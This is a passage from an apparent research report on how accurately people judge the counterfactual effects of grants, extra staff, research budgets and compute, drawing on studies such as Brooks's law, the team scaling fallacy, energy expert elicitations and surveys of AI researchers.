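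The researchers asked women in the two programmes to imagine 100 similar women from their neighbourhood who had applied and got in, and 100 who had applied but not got in, and to estimate how many in each group were running a business. The difference between the two numbers is the effect they believed the programme had. On average, franchise women put it at 12.3 percentage points, against a measured 11.9, and grant women at 10.6, against 12.9. Franchise women were also accurate about the effect on paid work for others, while grant women were less so. The questions covered only what kind of work women did, so they don't show whether the women had noticed that the programmes' effects on income, which were large in the first year, had vanished by this time.

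The women were less accurate about the levels. They tended to guess too many self-employed women both with and without the programme, but these errors mostly cancelled when one guess was subtracted from the other. Someone who guesses 42 and 30 when the true figures are 36 and 24 still gets the difference of 12 right. As with predictions of project time, the errors can cancel only if people estimate both figures.

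The women's estimates of their own chance of being self-employed without the programme were so high that they implied the programme had reduced self-employment. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who have learned to run a business may forget that they once didn't know how, and people tend to credit success to themselves rather than to help. The first reason fits the finding that franchise women, who had received training, overestimated the most. The question format may also have contributed, because the women gave numbers out of 100 for others but chose from phrases such as "probably" for themselves. The researchers used phrases because about a quarter of the women could not say which was more likely, a 75% chance of rain or a 25% chance of sun.

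The Nairobi women overestimated how well they would have done without help, while the Nigerian winners underestimated it. A forecaster therefore can't correct such answers by always lowering them.

### A change people can remember

People's estimates of their own counterfactual have been most accurate for a small, recent change. The evaluation researchers Mueller, Gaus and Rech proposed in 2014 that evaluators without a control group ask participants to rate themselves now and then rate how they would be if they had not taken part. The difference is the estimated effect. Mueller and Gaus (2018), in *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions*, tested the method in 40 small online trials with 800 people in all. In each trial, ten people watched a seven-minute video about organ donation and ten did not. Depending on the trial, they rated either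 their knowledge of the subject or their attitudes to it from 0 to 6. Averaging the results that Mueller and Gaus list for each trial gives the following:

| Outcome | After the video | Own estimate without it | Control group | Estimated effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (20 trials) | 5.00 | 3.96 | 3.74 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Attitudes (20 trials) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

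Viewers were almost exactly right about their attitudes and underestimated what they had learned by about a sixth. Mueller and Gaus concluded that the method was accurate whether or not people had finished academic secondary school, and whether the two ratings appeared together or at opposite ends of the questionnaire.

The test was easy because the viewers had been in the no-video state ten minutes earlier and could remember it. Their ratings were also opinions about themselves, so they only had to work out how they would have filled in a form. An earlier study by Mueller and Gaus found the method less accurate for self-reported behaviour than for attitudes. They attributed this to the many influences on behaviour, which people would have to weigh against the programme. Even more things influence a year of research output, and a researcher can't remember a version of that year with half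 the compute.

### Which explanations fit

The Nigerian winners may have overrated their prize because they compared their firms before and after receiving it, and so credited the money with growth that would have happened anyway. That can't explain the losers' answers, because they never received the money. They more likely assumed that a firm with $50,000 more would be much bigger, much as the trainees put their faith in expensive courses. Researchers asked how much AI tools have already helped can compare before with after, as the winners could, but those asked what they would do with ten times the compute are in the losers' position.

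Another possible explanation is effort justification, the tendency to overrate something because you worked for it. It could account for some of the trainees' answers, since the expensive courses probably also took more of their time, and the data can't separate the two explanations. But the Nigerian losers exaggerated too, and they had put no effort into using the money. The video is a weak test of effort justification because watching it took only seven minutes.

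People may also not know how those without the resource fared. This seems plausible for the Nigerian winners, who competed in a national contest and may never have met a losing semi-finalist. But women in Nairobi knew roughly how many of their neighbours were self-employed without the programme and still gave inflated answers about themselves. The students made a similar mistake when they recalled how they usually met deadlines but did not apply that record to the task at hand. Knowing the comparison group's outcomes may be necessary for a good estimate, but it is evidently not enough.

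People's estimates were best when the effect was large and when the question was whether something would happen at all, such as whether they would run a firm or work for themselves. They did badly on how much a firm would grow. "How much less would your team have produced with half the compute?" is also a question about size, the kind the Nigerian entrants got wrong. A researcher can probably say more reliably whether the team would have run a particular large experiment.

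### Business owners, trainees and scientists

Scientists might estimate better than the people in these trials, because they are comfortable with percentages and understand control groups, and many have worked through several changes in budget or staff. But education made no difference in the video trials, and experience of moderate changes may not help with predicting the effect of a tenfold one. The Nigerian business owners are the closest match, because they ran small organisations and had to estimate how money would affect their output. Their task was easier in one respect, because the value of research mostly can't be counted the way employees and sales can.

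There is little direct evidence on experts. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, after more than a decade of looking, they knew of only three earlier studies that compared participants' evaluations with measured effects. They saw little evidence that either novices or experts could judge a programme's effect by answering survey questions. METR has since made the same comparison for software developers using AI tools.

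Research funders could run a similar check on scientists by choosing at random among proposals they rate about equally good, then asking winners and losers what they would have published had the draw gone the other way. The comparison could mislead, because scientists who lose one grant often find money elsewhere. The losers' publications would show what happens without that particular grant, while winners might imagine having no money at all.

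## Can people judge what more staff would add?

Much of a research grant pays for people, so a scientist who predicts what more money would do is often predicting what more staff would do. An accurate prediction has to account for the work the new staff would do and the time everyone would spend training them, keeping them informed and coordinating with them.

### What extra people add and what they cost

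Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012), in *The team scaling fallacy*, list the gains from larger teams that earlier research had found. A larger team can divide the work, give people the tasks that suit them best, and draw on more knowledge. It also has spare people to reassign when plans change.

Fred Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, explains why these gains run out. Ten people can pick cotton ten times as fast as one, because they hardly need to talk to each other. Other work has to happen in order, and extra people do nothing to shorten it, just as a pregnancy takes nine months however many women are available. Brooks thought much of debugging was like this. Most projects lie somewhere between the two, and for these, extra staff bring training and communication costs. Training costs rise in proportion to the number of newcomers, but communication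 can grow much faster. If everyone in a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, then

number of links = n(n − 1)/2

Three people form 3 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. Suppose each pair spends half an hour a week talking, and everyone works 40 hours. Ten people then have 355 hours a week left for other work, twenty have 610 and forty have 820, but sixty have only 630. Real organisations avoid this by splitting into groups that need to know little about each other's work, though somebody still has to combine the results.

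People may also work less hard in a larger team, which psychologists call social loafing. Staats and colleagues add that members of larger teams tend to be less satisfied and less willing to help one another.

### Brooks's law

Brooks claimed that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he admitted this was an outrageous oversimplification. His example is a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. If the estimates for the rest are right, 9 person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working. That leaves 7 person-months of work, and five people can do only 5 of them in the last month.

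Training explains only part of Brooks's conclusion that the project would finish as late as if nobody had joined. The original three people would have finished the 9 person-months of work at the end of month five. Five people, once trained, would finish the remaining 7 about 0.6 months sooner. Dividing the work again and testing it more would have to add another 3 person-months to cancel that gain. Brooks expected both to take time but did not say how much.

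McConnell (1999) argued in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* that a project finishing later after hiring is weak evidence for Brooks's law. In his example, a team plans to finish in 12 months, adds two people in month 11, sets a new date of month 14 and finishes in month 16. The developers blame the new staff, but the month 14 date was a guess, and nobody can know when the project would have finished without the new staff. McConnell also thought that a month of training was absurdly long for a project only two months old, and that most late projects are much further from finished than their managers believe, which leaves newcomers time to become useful. Managers who believe in Brooks's law and managers who hire anyway both rely on a counterfactual estimate.

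Data on completed projects do not settle the dispute either. QSM, a company that sells software estimation tools, found that large projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, though they had more defects and higher costs. Small projects finished somewhat sooner with extra staff, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, large teams finished about the same amount of work only 12 days sooner on average. These figures suggest that large teams waste effort, but not that they finish later. They also compare different projects, and managers may have put more people on the harder ones. Testing Brooks's law would require adding staff to some late projects and not to others, preferably at random.

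### The team scaling fallacy

Staats and colleagues asked whether people anticipate these costs. They define the team scaling fallacy as a tendency to increasingly underestimate the labour a project needs as the team grows. In their first experiment, 267 executive MBA students, randomly assigned to teams of two or four, built a human figure from 50 Lego pieces. Each team had up to half an hour to plan, during which one member at a time could look at the model. The team was then timed as it assembled the figure, including any time spent correcting mistakes.

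The researchers counted person-minutes, so a team of four that takes ten minutes uses 40. Pairs averaged 36.3 person-minutes and teams of four averaged 52.6. The teams of four finished in about 13 minutes and the pairs in about 18, so doubling the team made it only 1.4 times as fast.

At another university, 178 undergraduates saw the instructions and a picture of the model, then estimated how many person-minutes either a pair or a team of four would take to build it. They could earn up to $2 for accuracy. They expected the larger team to use more labour, but their estimates were too low for both sizes. The average estimate was 22.9 person-minutes for pairs, which was 13.4 too low, and 30.1 for teams of four, which was 22.6 too low.

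Part of that growing gap would appear even if people understood the effect of team size perfectly, because someone who underestimates every job by the same percentage misses by more minutes on a longer job. If the observers had underestimated by the same percentage for teams of four as for pairs, their estimates for teams of four would have been 19.4 person-minutes too low. Misjudging team size therefore explains only about a third of the growth in the error. The observers' average estimates imply that doubling the team makes it 1.5 times as fast, close to the true figure of 1.4.

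The error was larger in the second experiment. 80 MBA students built a 188-piece set, and each estimated the labour for both team sizes before learning which team they would join. Another 197 undergraduates, who built nothing, also estimated both.

| Person-minutes | Team of two | Team of four | Implied speed-up from doubling the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: measured | 36.3 | 52.6 | 1.4x |
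| First experiment: observers | 22.9 | 30.1 | 1.5x |
| Second experiment: measured | 72.4 | 111.5 | 1.3x |
| Second experiment: builders | 34.1 | 42.8 | 1.6x |
| Second experiment: observers | 50.0 | 47.1 | 2.1x |

The observers' averages in the second experiment imply that four people work slightly more than twice as fast as two, with no loss from adding people. The builders expected some loss but too little. Their estimates of the labour were worse than the observers', perhaps because the planning fallacy affected how they judged their own work. But the ratio of their estimates for the two team sizes was closer to the truth, because much of the error cancelled. Individually, 84% of observers and 75% of builders expected too small a difference in labour between the two team sizes. The measured figures come from only 26 teams, so the true speed-up is uncertain.

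Staats and colleagues think people pay more attention to what a larger team gains than to what it loses. When asked to explain their estimates, 54% of the observers mentioned a benefit of size and 38% a cost. Those who mentioned benefits expected larger teams to need relatively less labour, and those who mentioned costs expected them to need slightly more. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the observers gave their reasons after their estimates and may have been justifying numbers they reached some other way.

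If the explanation is right, the standard advice to break a job into parts could backfire. Doing so usually raises estimates, but a list of parts may leave out the work of joining them together, which grows with the team.

### Professional estimators

Lego builders have little practice and no stake in the result, so Staats and colleagues also studied 1,118 projects at a large software company, where trained sales staff estimated each project's hours before work began. Teams ranged from 2 to 151 people, with a median of 12. The estimates were accurate on average. The average project used 4% fewer hours than estimated, although individual projects ranged from 63% under to 274% over.

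Larger teams overran their estimates by slightly more. After adjusting for the estimated size of the project and other differences, ten more people on a team were associated with an overrun about 2 percentage points higher. In a subset of 594 projects, where the researchers could also adjust for the customer and the amount of code, the figure was about 1 point. That difference can determine whether a project makes a profit, but it hardly matters to a forecaster who wants to know whether doubling a team multiplies output by 1.3 or 2.

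Even this small effect may have causes other than misjudging team size. The estimators did not know exactly how many people would work on a project, and managers may have added people to projects that were running late. The pattern remained when the researchers counted only people who had joined by the midpoint, which makes the second explanation less likely. The software estimators probably did better than the Lego observers because they had training, records and regular feedback on similar projects. A research manager imagining a laboratory twice its present size has none of these for one that large.

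### When large teams do better than their members think

People who work in a large team can make the opposite mistake. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned workers recruited online to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had an hour to find reports of damage in 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines, classify the damage and place it on a map. Workers could talk in chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves. Their pay depended on how long they were active and how well their team did.

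The researchers scored each team's map from 0 to 1, combining the share of the known damage the team found with the share of its reports that were correct. Larger teams scored higher, but people working alone had the highest output per person. People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than solo workers and spent a smaller share of their time classifying, the hardest part of the job.

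This looks like the Lego result, but Mao and colleagues also compared the teams with people who did not cooperate, by drawing groups at random from the 18 people who had worked alone and pooling their reports. At small sizes, the pooled groups generally beat the real teams. With 16 or more people, the real teams scored higher, averaging 0.54 against 0.35. The pooled groups found more of the damage but also accumulated wrong reports, while people in real teams could see and correct each other's work. In an hour, the largest teams did about as well as the volunteers who had mapped the real typhoon in 12 hours.

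Many members of the larger teams complained afterwards that there were too many people to coordinate and that a smaller team would have been more effective. This was true of output per person but not of total output. Nobody asked them for a numerical estimate, so their complaints are weak evidence of how accurate one would have been. But the complaints suggest that people inside a large team notice the messages and confusion and cannot see what a smaller team would have missed. The Lego observers, who only imagined a larger team, thought mostly about the extra labor.

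The two kinds of task also differ in that four people building one small figure get in each other's way, while 32 people reading tweets mostly don't. The scoring probably understates what the largest teams could do, because there were only 49 pieces of damage to find and no team could score above 1. The experiment also had only four teams each of 8, 16 and 32 people, which is too few to show exactly how quickly the returns diminish.

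### Returns to staff in research

A forecaster needs the output elasticity of labour, the exponent a in the Cobb-Douglas function. Data on software teams offer a rough proxy. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) examined 201 open-source projects on GitHub, chosen to cover teams from 2 people to more than 1,000. They found that doubling the team was associated with 22–30% less output per member. A team twice the size would produce 1.4 to 1.56 times as much, and a team half the size 64–71% as much, which implies an exponent of 0.49 to 0.64.

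These figures measure the amount of code, not its value. Open-source projects count anyone who contributes as a member, so a large team may include many people who changed a few lines and left, which lowers the average. The estimate also compares teams with similar patterns of collaboration, but those patterns change as teams grow, which could shift the result. Earlier studies of similar data disagreed, and some found that people in larger teams produced more. Gote and colleagues think poor selection of projects and poor measures can produce that finding.

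Adding staff might increase output more or less in research than in software. Some experiments need very large groups. LIGO, which detected gravitational waves, had more than 1,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small*. The same article cites research in which small groups were more efficient and more creative.

Comparing the output of large and small laboratories can overstate what extra staff add, because successful scientists attract more money and staff. If laboratories with ten people publish twice as much as laboratories with five, part of the difference may come from better leaders, who would have published more than the others even with five people.

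The whole field poses a separate problem. The economist Charles Jones described a "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. In growth models, economists represent it with an exponent on the number of researchers:

new ideas = constant × researchers^λ

The constant depends on what the field already knows, among other things. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce 1.4 times as many ideas, and ten times as many produce 3.2 times as many. Nobody can double the number of researchers in a field while holding everything else fixed, so economists have to infer λ from periods when staff, equipment and knowledge all grew together.

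A laboratory head can't easily see when a new hire's work duplicates work done elsewhere. If two laboratories each hire a postdoc and both postdocs make the same discovery, each head can truthfully say that the new postdoc produced a discovery, but the field has gained only one. Adding up the heads' estimates would therefore exaggerate the field's gain, even if each estimate was accurate for that head's own laboratory.

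No known study has asked scientists what another postdoc or engineer would add and then checked their answers against what happened when one arrived. The closest is *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025), which uses a survey of professors at about 150 US institutions. The survey asked how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents for an extra dollar of funding and $68 for one less hour of administration. A professor who would pay more for funding probably expects to do more with it, so the researchers combined the answers with a model of what professors want from their work to estimate how productive each professor believed they were.

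These estimates were higher for professors with more publications, citations and grants, so professors have some idea of how productive they are. But a professor can know that they publish more than a colleague without knowing how much one more person would add. The questions were also hypothetical, and they were about money and time rather than staff. The model assumes that doubling both funding and time doubles a researcher's output, so it can't show whether laboratories lose efficiency as they grow.

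Funders could use a lottery to test scientists' estimates about postdoc positions, as they could for grants, by asking laboratory heads for their predictions before the draw.

### Twice the people or twice the speed

Asking researchers what they would produce with twice the staff is different from asking what they would produce if all their staff worked twice as fast, although the questions sound alike and both involve twice the labour. Doubling headcount adds people who need training and contact with everyone else, which doubling speed does not. Faster staff can also shorten work that has to be done in order, while extra staff cannot.

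Suppose a project has 6 weeks of work that must happen in sequence and 24 person-weeks that a team can divide. Four people finish in 6 + 24/4 = 12 weeks. Eight people need 6 + 24/8 = 9 weeks, not counting any extra coordination as the links between team members rise from 6 to 28. Four people working twice as fast need 6 weeks. Adding people who work at normal speed cannot beat that, because the sequential work alone takes 6 weeks.

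The exponents from GitHub imply something similar. If doubling everyone's speed doubles output, matching that by hiring alone would take three to four times as many people. The gap would be smaller where staff spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, because faster people would mostly start waiting sooner. Extra people can even be better than extra speed when a team lacks a skill or, as in the typhoon experiment, benefits from having more people check the work.

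Someone who says that AI tools are as useful as doubling everyone's speed is usually making a larger claim than someone who says they are as useful as doubling the staff. The first is an estimate of serial labour acceleration, the factor by which all staff, working without AI, would have to speed up equally for the gain to be as useful as their AI help. The second is an estimate of parallel labour acceleration, the factor by which headcount would have to grow instead. Survey questions about how many copies of themselves researchers would need to replace their AI tools measure something close to the parallel figure. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how research output grows with staff, which is poorly measured.

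## Can experts judge what a larger research budget would buy?

A government never finds out what its research programme would have achieved on a different budget. In energy research, analysts have tried to estimate this by asking experts what a technology will cost in 2030 if public research spending is low, medium or high. The difference between an expert's forecasts for two budgets is an estimate of what the extra money would buy.

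### How an elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical judgements from specialists, usually with uncertainty ranges. Analysts developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly for decisions about extreme events, such as whether to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. In *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues review 26 energy studies that used this method. In one of these, *The Future Prospect of PV and CSP Solar Technologies*, Bosetti, Catenacci and colleagues asked sixteen European experts how research spending would affect the cost of solar power.

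The analysts first choose a quantity whose value everyone will be able to agree on when the date being forecast arrives. The FEEM team chose the levelised cost of electricity, which is the cost of building and running a power plant divided by the electricity it generates over its lifetime.

The energy studies used between 3 and 163 experts, with an average of 18. Adding experts soon stops helping much, because people who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging four experts' estimates then cuts the typical error by 21% compared with a single expert's, averaging sixteen cuts it by 27%, and no number of experts can cut it by more than 29%. Verdolini and colleagues therefore put the variety of experts ahead of their number, and the FEEM panel included experts from universities, companies and international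 institutions.

Before asking for numbers, interviewers usually warn experts about common biases such as overconfidence, which here means giving ranges that are too narrow, and anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure that comes to mind. Some teams also ask about extreme outcomes first, so that experts don't start from today's cost and adjust it slightly. Warnings reduce these biases but don't remove them, and experts get feedback on their estimates of 2030 costs too late to learn from it.

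The expert then gives a low, a middle and a high cost, usually the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If the 10th percentile is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the expert sees a one-in-ten chance that solar electricity will cost less than that. Alternatively, the interviewer names a cost and asks how likely the technology is to reach it. The first method tends to produce ranges that are too narrow, and the second may lead people to anchor on the cost they are given. The FEEM team used both methods, which makes inconsistent answers easier to spot.

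Finally, the expert answers again for each budget. FEEM's solar experts considered $171 million a year, roughly what Europe was already spending, and then budgets 50% and 100% larger. Analysts usually average the experts' probability distributions with equal weights, though some give more weight to experts who did well on test questions. Others show each expert's answers separately, because an average can hide disagreements that the people setting the budget should know about.

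### What the energy experts expected

Anadon, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Too early to pick winners*, combined elicitations that teams at FEEM, Harvard and the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) ran between 2009 and 2011. The 114 experts covered nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture, which traps the carbon dioxide from power plants. For each increase in the budget, the researchers calculated

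return = (cost with smaller budget − cost with larger budget) / cost with smaller budget

If an expert expects solar electricity to cost 10 cents on the low budget and 8 cents on the medium one, the implied return is 20%. The median return from raising the budget from low to medium was about 20% for every technology except carbon capture, where it was 40%.

These similar returns came from very different increases in spending. The medium budget was 1.5 to 16 times the low one, depending on the study. For solar, the high budget was $342 million a year in the FEEM study and $4.1 billion a year in the Harvard one, and the medium budget in the UMass study was smaller than the low budget in either of the others. If a 20% lower cost counts as 25% more output (1/0.8), it implies an output elasticity of 0.55 when the budget rises by half and 0.08 when it rises 16-fold.

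Anadon and colleagues concluded that returns diminish, because the return per extra million dollars fell as the increase grew. The same pattern would appear if experts hardly noticed the size of the increase and answered "about 20%" every time. People often respond this way when surveys ask what they would pay for an environmental benefit, offering similar amounts for a small benefit and a large one. Anadon and colleagues suspected that their experts were also insensitive to exact amounts, so they compared low, medium and high budgets within each study. Diminishing returns are still plausible, but these answers are weak evidence of how fast they set in.

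A different analysis of similar data gives a much smaller effect. Verdolini and colleagues report that, in a study by Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini, moving from a low to a high budget lowered the experts' median cost estimates by about 4% for solar, 2% for bioenergy and 1% for nuclear power and biofuels. So the same kind of interview has produced an estimated effect of 20% or of a few per cent, depending on how analysts combined the answers.

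Larger budgets are hard to judge partly because an expert who gives a range of costs for each budget doesn't say how the ranges are linked. Anadon and colleagues assumed that if solar power turned out expensive on the low budget, it would also have been expensive on the high one, to the same degree. When they instead assumed that outcomes on the two budgets were unrelated, some of the simulated returns were negative, as if the extra money had raised costs. They thought their main conclusions held either way, but the estimated return depends on the link they had to assume.

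Experts also disagreed with each other, and this disagreement accounted for more than half of the total uncertainty in most of the Harvard and FEEM results. The rest came from individual experts' own ranges. At the high solar budget, disagreement accounted for 81% of the uncertainty among Harvard's American experts but only 17% among FEEM's mostly European ones. The teams also disagreed about where money would do the most good, and each of the five technologies ranked first or second for at least one team. Verdolini and colleagues add that the budget's effect on the median cost was small compared with the range of costs the experts thought possible.

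Few of the energy studies asked what would happen if a government cut its research budget drastically, so there is even less evidence on the effect of halving a budget than on the effect of doubling it.

### Checking the forecasts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. They also tested simple statistical models, including one kind that assumes costs fall by a fixed percentage each year and another that assumes they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

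The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six. The researchers warn against concluding that models always forecast better, because they had few technologies to compare and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

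The experts' pessimism contrasts with the optimism of people planning their own projects. Meng and colleagues attribute the rapid fall in costs to changes across the energy sector, driven by government policies and social and market forces. An expert thinking about laboratories and research budgets could easily miss these changes.

The comparison tests the cost forecasts but not the predicted effect of a larger budget. Suppose an expert predicted that electricity would cost 10 cents with the low budget and 8 cents with the high one, a 20% reduction. Suppose also that the government spent the low amount and electricity ended up costing 5 cents, half the forecast. The predicted 20% reduction could still be right, if the high budget would have brought the cost down to 4 cents. It could also be far too high, if cheaper manufacturing caused the whole fall in cost and more research would have changed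 nothing.

Experts do revise their forecasts when they see results. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) questioned 163 wind specialists for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*. Costs then fell quickly for five years, and the specialists in a follow-up survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half what the earlier group had predicted. But they could not tell from the falling costs how much of the fall was due to research spending.

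Experts may do better if analysts ask them only about what they know at first hand. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much they must be customised for each site. The researchers then used records of other technologies to estimate from these ratings how fast costs fall as production grows. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. For a research budget, analysts could ask scientists which projects they turned down or delayed for lack of money, then estimate the value of those projects from the records of similar ones.

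### Scientists on their own funding

Scientists know their own work better than an energy expert knows a whole industry, but they also have more at stake. Fast Grants, a programme that gave scientists quick funding for COVID-19 research, surveyed its recipients, and 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked (Marginal Revolution, *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, 2021). The organisers concluded that the funding system keeps some of the best scientists from doing the work they think most important. That may be true, but the question was about the direction of research, not how much more or better research the scientists would produce.

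In the same survey, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. The professors in the national survey used by Bertolotti and colleagues expected to spend an average of 4.5 hours of a 48.5-hour week on fundraising, or 9%. Part of the gap must come from who answered, since the national survey included humanities professors, who need less money. Some of it may also come from the Fast Grants scientists describing the ordinary funding system to people who had set up an alternative to it and had given them money.

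In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used the same national survey to ask about funding in a way that made it harder for respondents to slant their answers. They offered each professor a hypothetical grant of random size and length that could pay for any project. The professors picked from five ways the grant might change their work, such as taking on riskier projects, working faster or expanding existing projects. Making a grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the share of professors choosing a given option by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not other professors.

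These small effects don't contradict the 78%, because the Fast Grants question asked about removing restrictions, and none of the professors' imagined grants had any. But it was harder for the professors to bias the comparison. A scientist who wants freer funding can see that answering "a lot" supports that cause. A professor who sees only one randomly chosen grant doesn't know how it differs from other people's, so a general habit of exaggerating would affect every group equally and cancel out.

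Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for an extra year. The researchers summarised the answers with a formula that has the same shape as the Cobb-Douglas function:

value of a grant = constant × amount^γ × duration^(1 − γ)

They estimated γ at about 0.8, so professors valued a 1% larger grant nearly four times as much as a 1% longer one. The estimate measures how much professors want money, not what they would do with it. Grants also help pay scientists' salaries and improve their chances of promotion, so a scientist might want one without expecting to produce much more.

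### What grants and equipment changed

The economists Jacob and Lefgren (2011) measured the effect of grants directly in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. The NIH largely funds applications in order of their review scores, so the economists could use the cut-off to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest the effect was small because scientists who missed out found money elsewhere.

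The 7% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of cutting the whole NIH budget. If every laboratory lost money at once, they would all seek replacement funding from the same few sources, and each lost dollar would probably do more damage.

Estimates based on scientists' beliefs can be much larger. In a model that Bertolotti and colleagues fitted to professors' survey answers, raising total funding by about 40%, distributed as it is now, would raise total scientific output by about 160%. This is partly because researchers in the model use their time differently when they have more money. The result isn't directly comparable with the effect of one NIH grant, because the model includes all kinds of knowledge and the NIH study measured publications. But the size of the gap suggests that scientists overestimate the effect of more money, that the model overstates the effect their answers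 imply, or both.

A grant's terms may matter more than its size. Myers and Tham describe a 2011 study by Azoulay and colleagues that compared leading biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with others funded by the NIH. HHMI grants are larger and longer and usually have fewer restrictions. The HHMI scientists produced more high-impact papers, but also more low-impact ones, and were more likely to change the direction of their research. This fits what the Fast Grants scientists said they would do, and it is a larger change than Myers and Tham found with hypothetical grants. However, HHMI and NIH grants differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

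Baruffaldi and Gaessler's *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* examines laboratories hit by fires, explosions and floods. Scientists who lost specialised equipment or materials they had built up for their own research produced substantially less for years afterwards, while those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly. The effect of losing a resource therefore depends heavily on how easily scientists can replace it, and a question about losing "half the budget" doesn't specify which half. Computing power is generic in this sense, but a laboratory can replace it only if someone has spare chips to sell.

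### When the respondent might get the money

People who depend on a budget can gain by exaggerating how much an increase would achieve or how much damage a cut would do. Both exaggerations make output look more sensitive to funding than it is, so asking about increases as well as cuts doesn't remove the bias.

The energy studies let researchers look for signs of self-interest by comparing experts with different employers. More than 60% of the UMass experts were academics, who often depend on public research money, and about 10% worked in industry. The UMass experts generally estimated a higher return on extra funding than the other two teams' experts did, except for solar. But UMass had chosen academics because it was interested in radical breakthroughs, and its budget increases were often proportionally larger, so self-interest isn't the only explanation. Other comparisons show no consistent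 pattern. Anadon and colleagues cite studies in which industry experts were more optimistic than academics about the future of solar power and more pessimistic about nuclear power. The teams published their experts' names but not who gave which answer, so no funder could reward an expert for a particular number, which removes one reason to exaggerate.

Bertolotti and colleagues asked professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding, so a professor who exaggerated the value of funding also had to claim they would accept a much lower salary. To find professors who give high figures for everything, the researchers also asked what they would pay for something unrelated to research, and mostly found no such pattern. The salaries that professors reported closely matched public records where these existed. This suggests that professors report checkable facts honestly, but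 it is weaker evidence that their answers about a hypothetical trade are accurate.

These checks detect people who exaggerate on purpose or give high numbers out of habit, but not people who sincerely overestimate what more money would achieve. The losing entrants in McKenzie's Nigerian competition overestimated what $50,000 would have done for their firms, even though they had no prize left to win.

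## What do AI researchers say about more or less compute, and can it be checked?

Since 2022, AI researchers have answered questions about compute in two large surveys, two informal polls and a set of interviews. The questions ranged from what people would do with a doubled budget to what would happen with 900 times the labour. The answers get less trustworthy as the imagined change grows.

### Talent or compute

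*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ran in mid-2022. CSET drew up a list of about 31,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or worked in industry in an AI-related role. Of these, 410 completed the survey and 123 answered part of it. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia.

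When asked about the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, 90% of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, and 52% gave large amounts of compute the same rating. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, they had rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or available researchers.

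Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, but people who used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough of it. They also more often made compute their first priority for extra money, according to CSET's summary. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-heavy work choose it and then run short. Limited compute can also affect which projects people choose. One respondent wrote that they would love more compute but were "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Someone who has adapted like this will not report a shortage, even if more compute would let them do better work. Staff at the leading AI companies probably resemble the heavy users more than the average respondent.

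The answers also aren't enough to work out an exponent. In a Cobb-Douglas function, an extra dollar spent on an input adds output in proportion to that input's exponent divided by the amount already spent on it. If a project spends four dollars on staff for every dollar on compute, a researcher who would rather have another dollar of staff is implying that labour's exponent is more than four times compute's. If the project spends equally on both, the same preference implies only that labour's exponent is larger.

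### Half the inputs for ten years

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, did ask for quantities. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if only half as much of some input had been available. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

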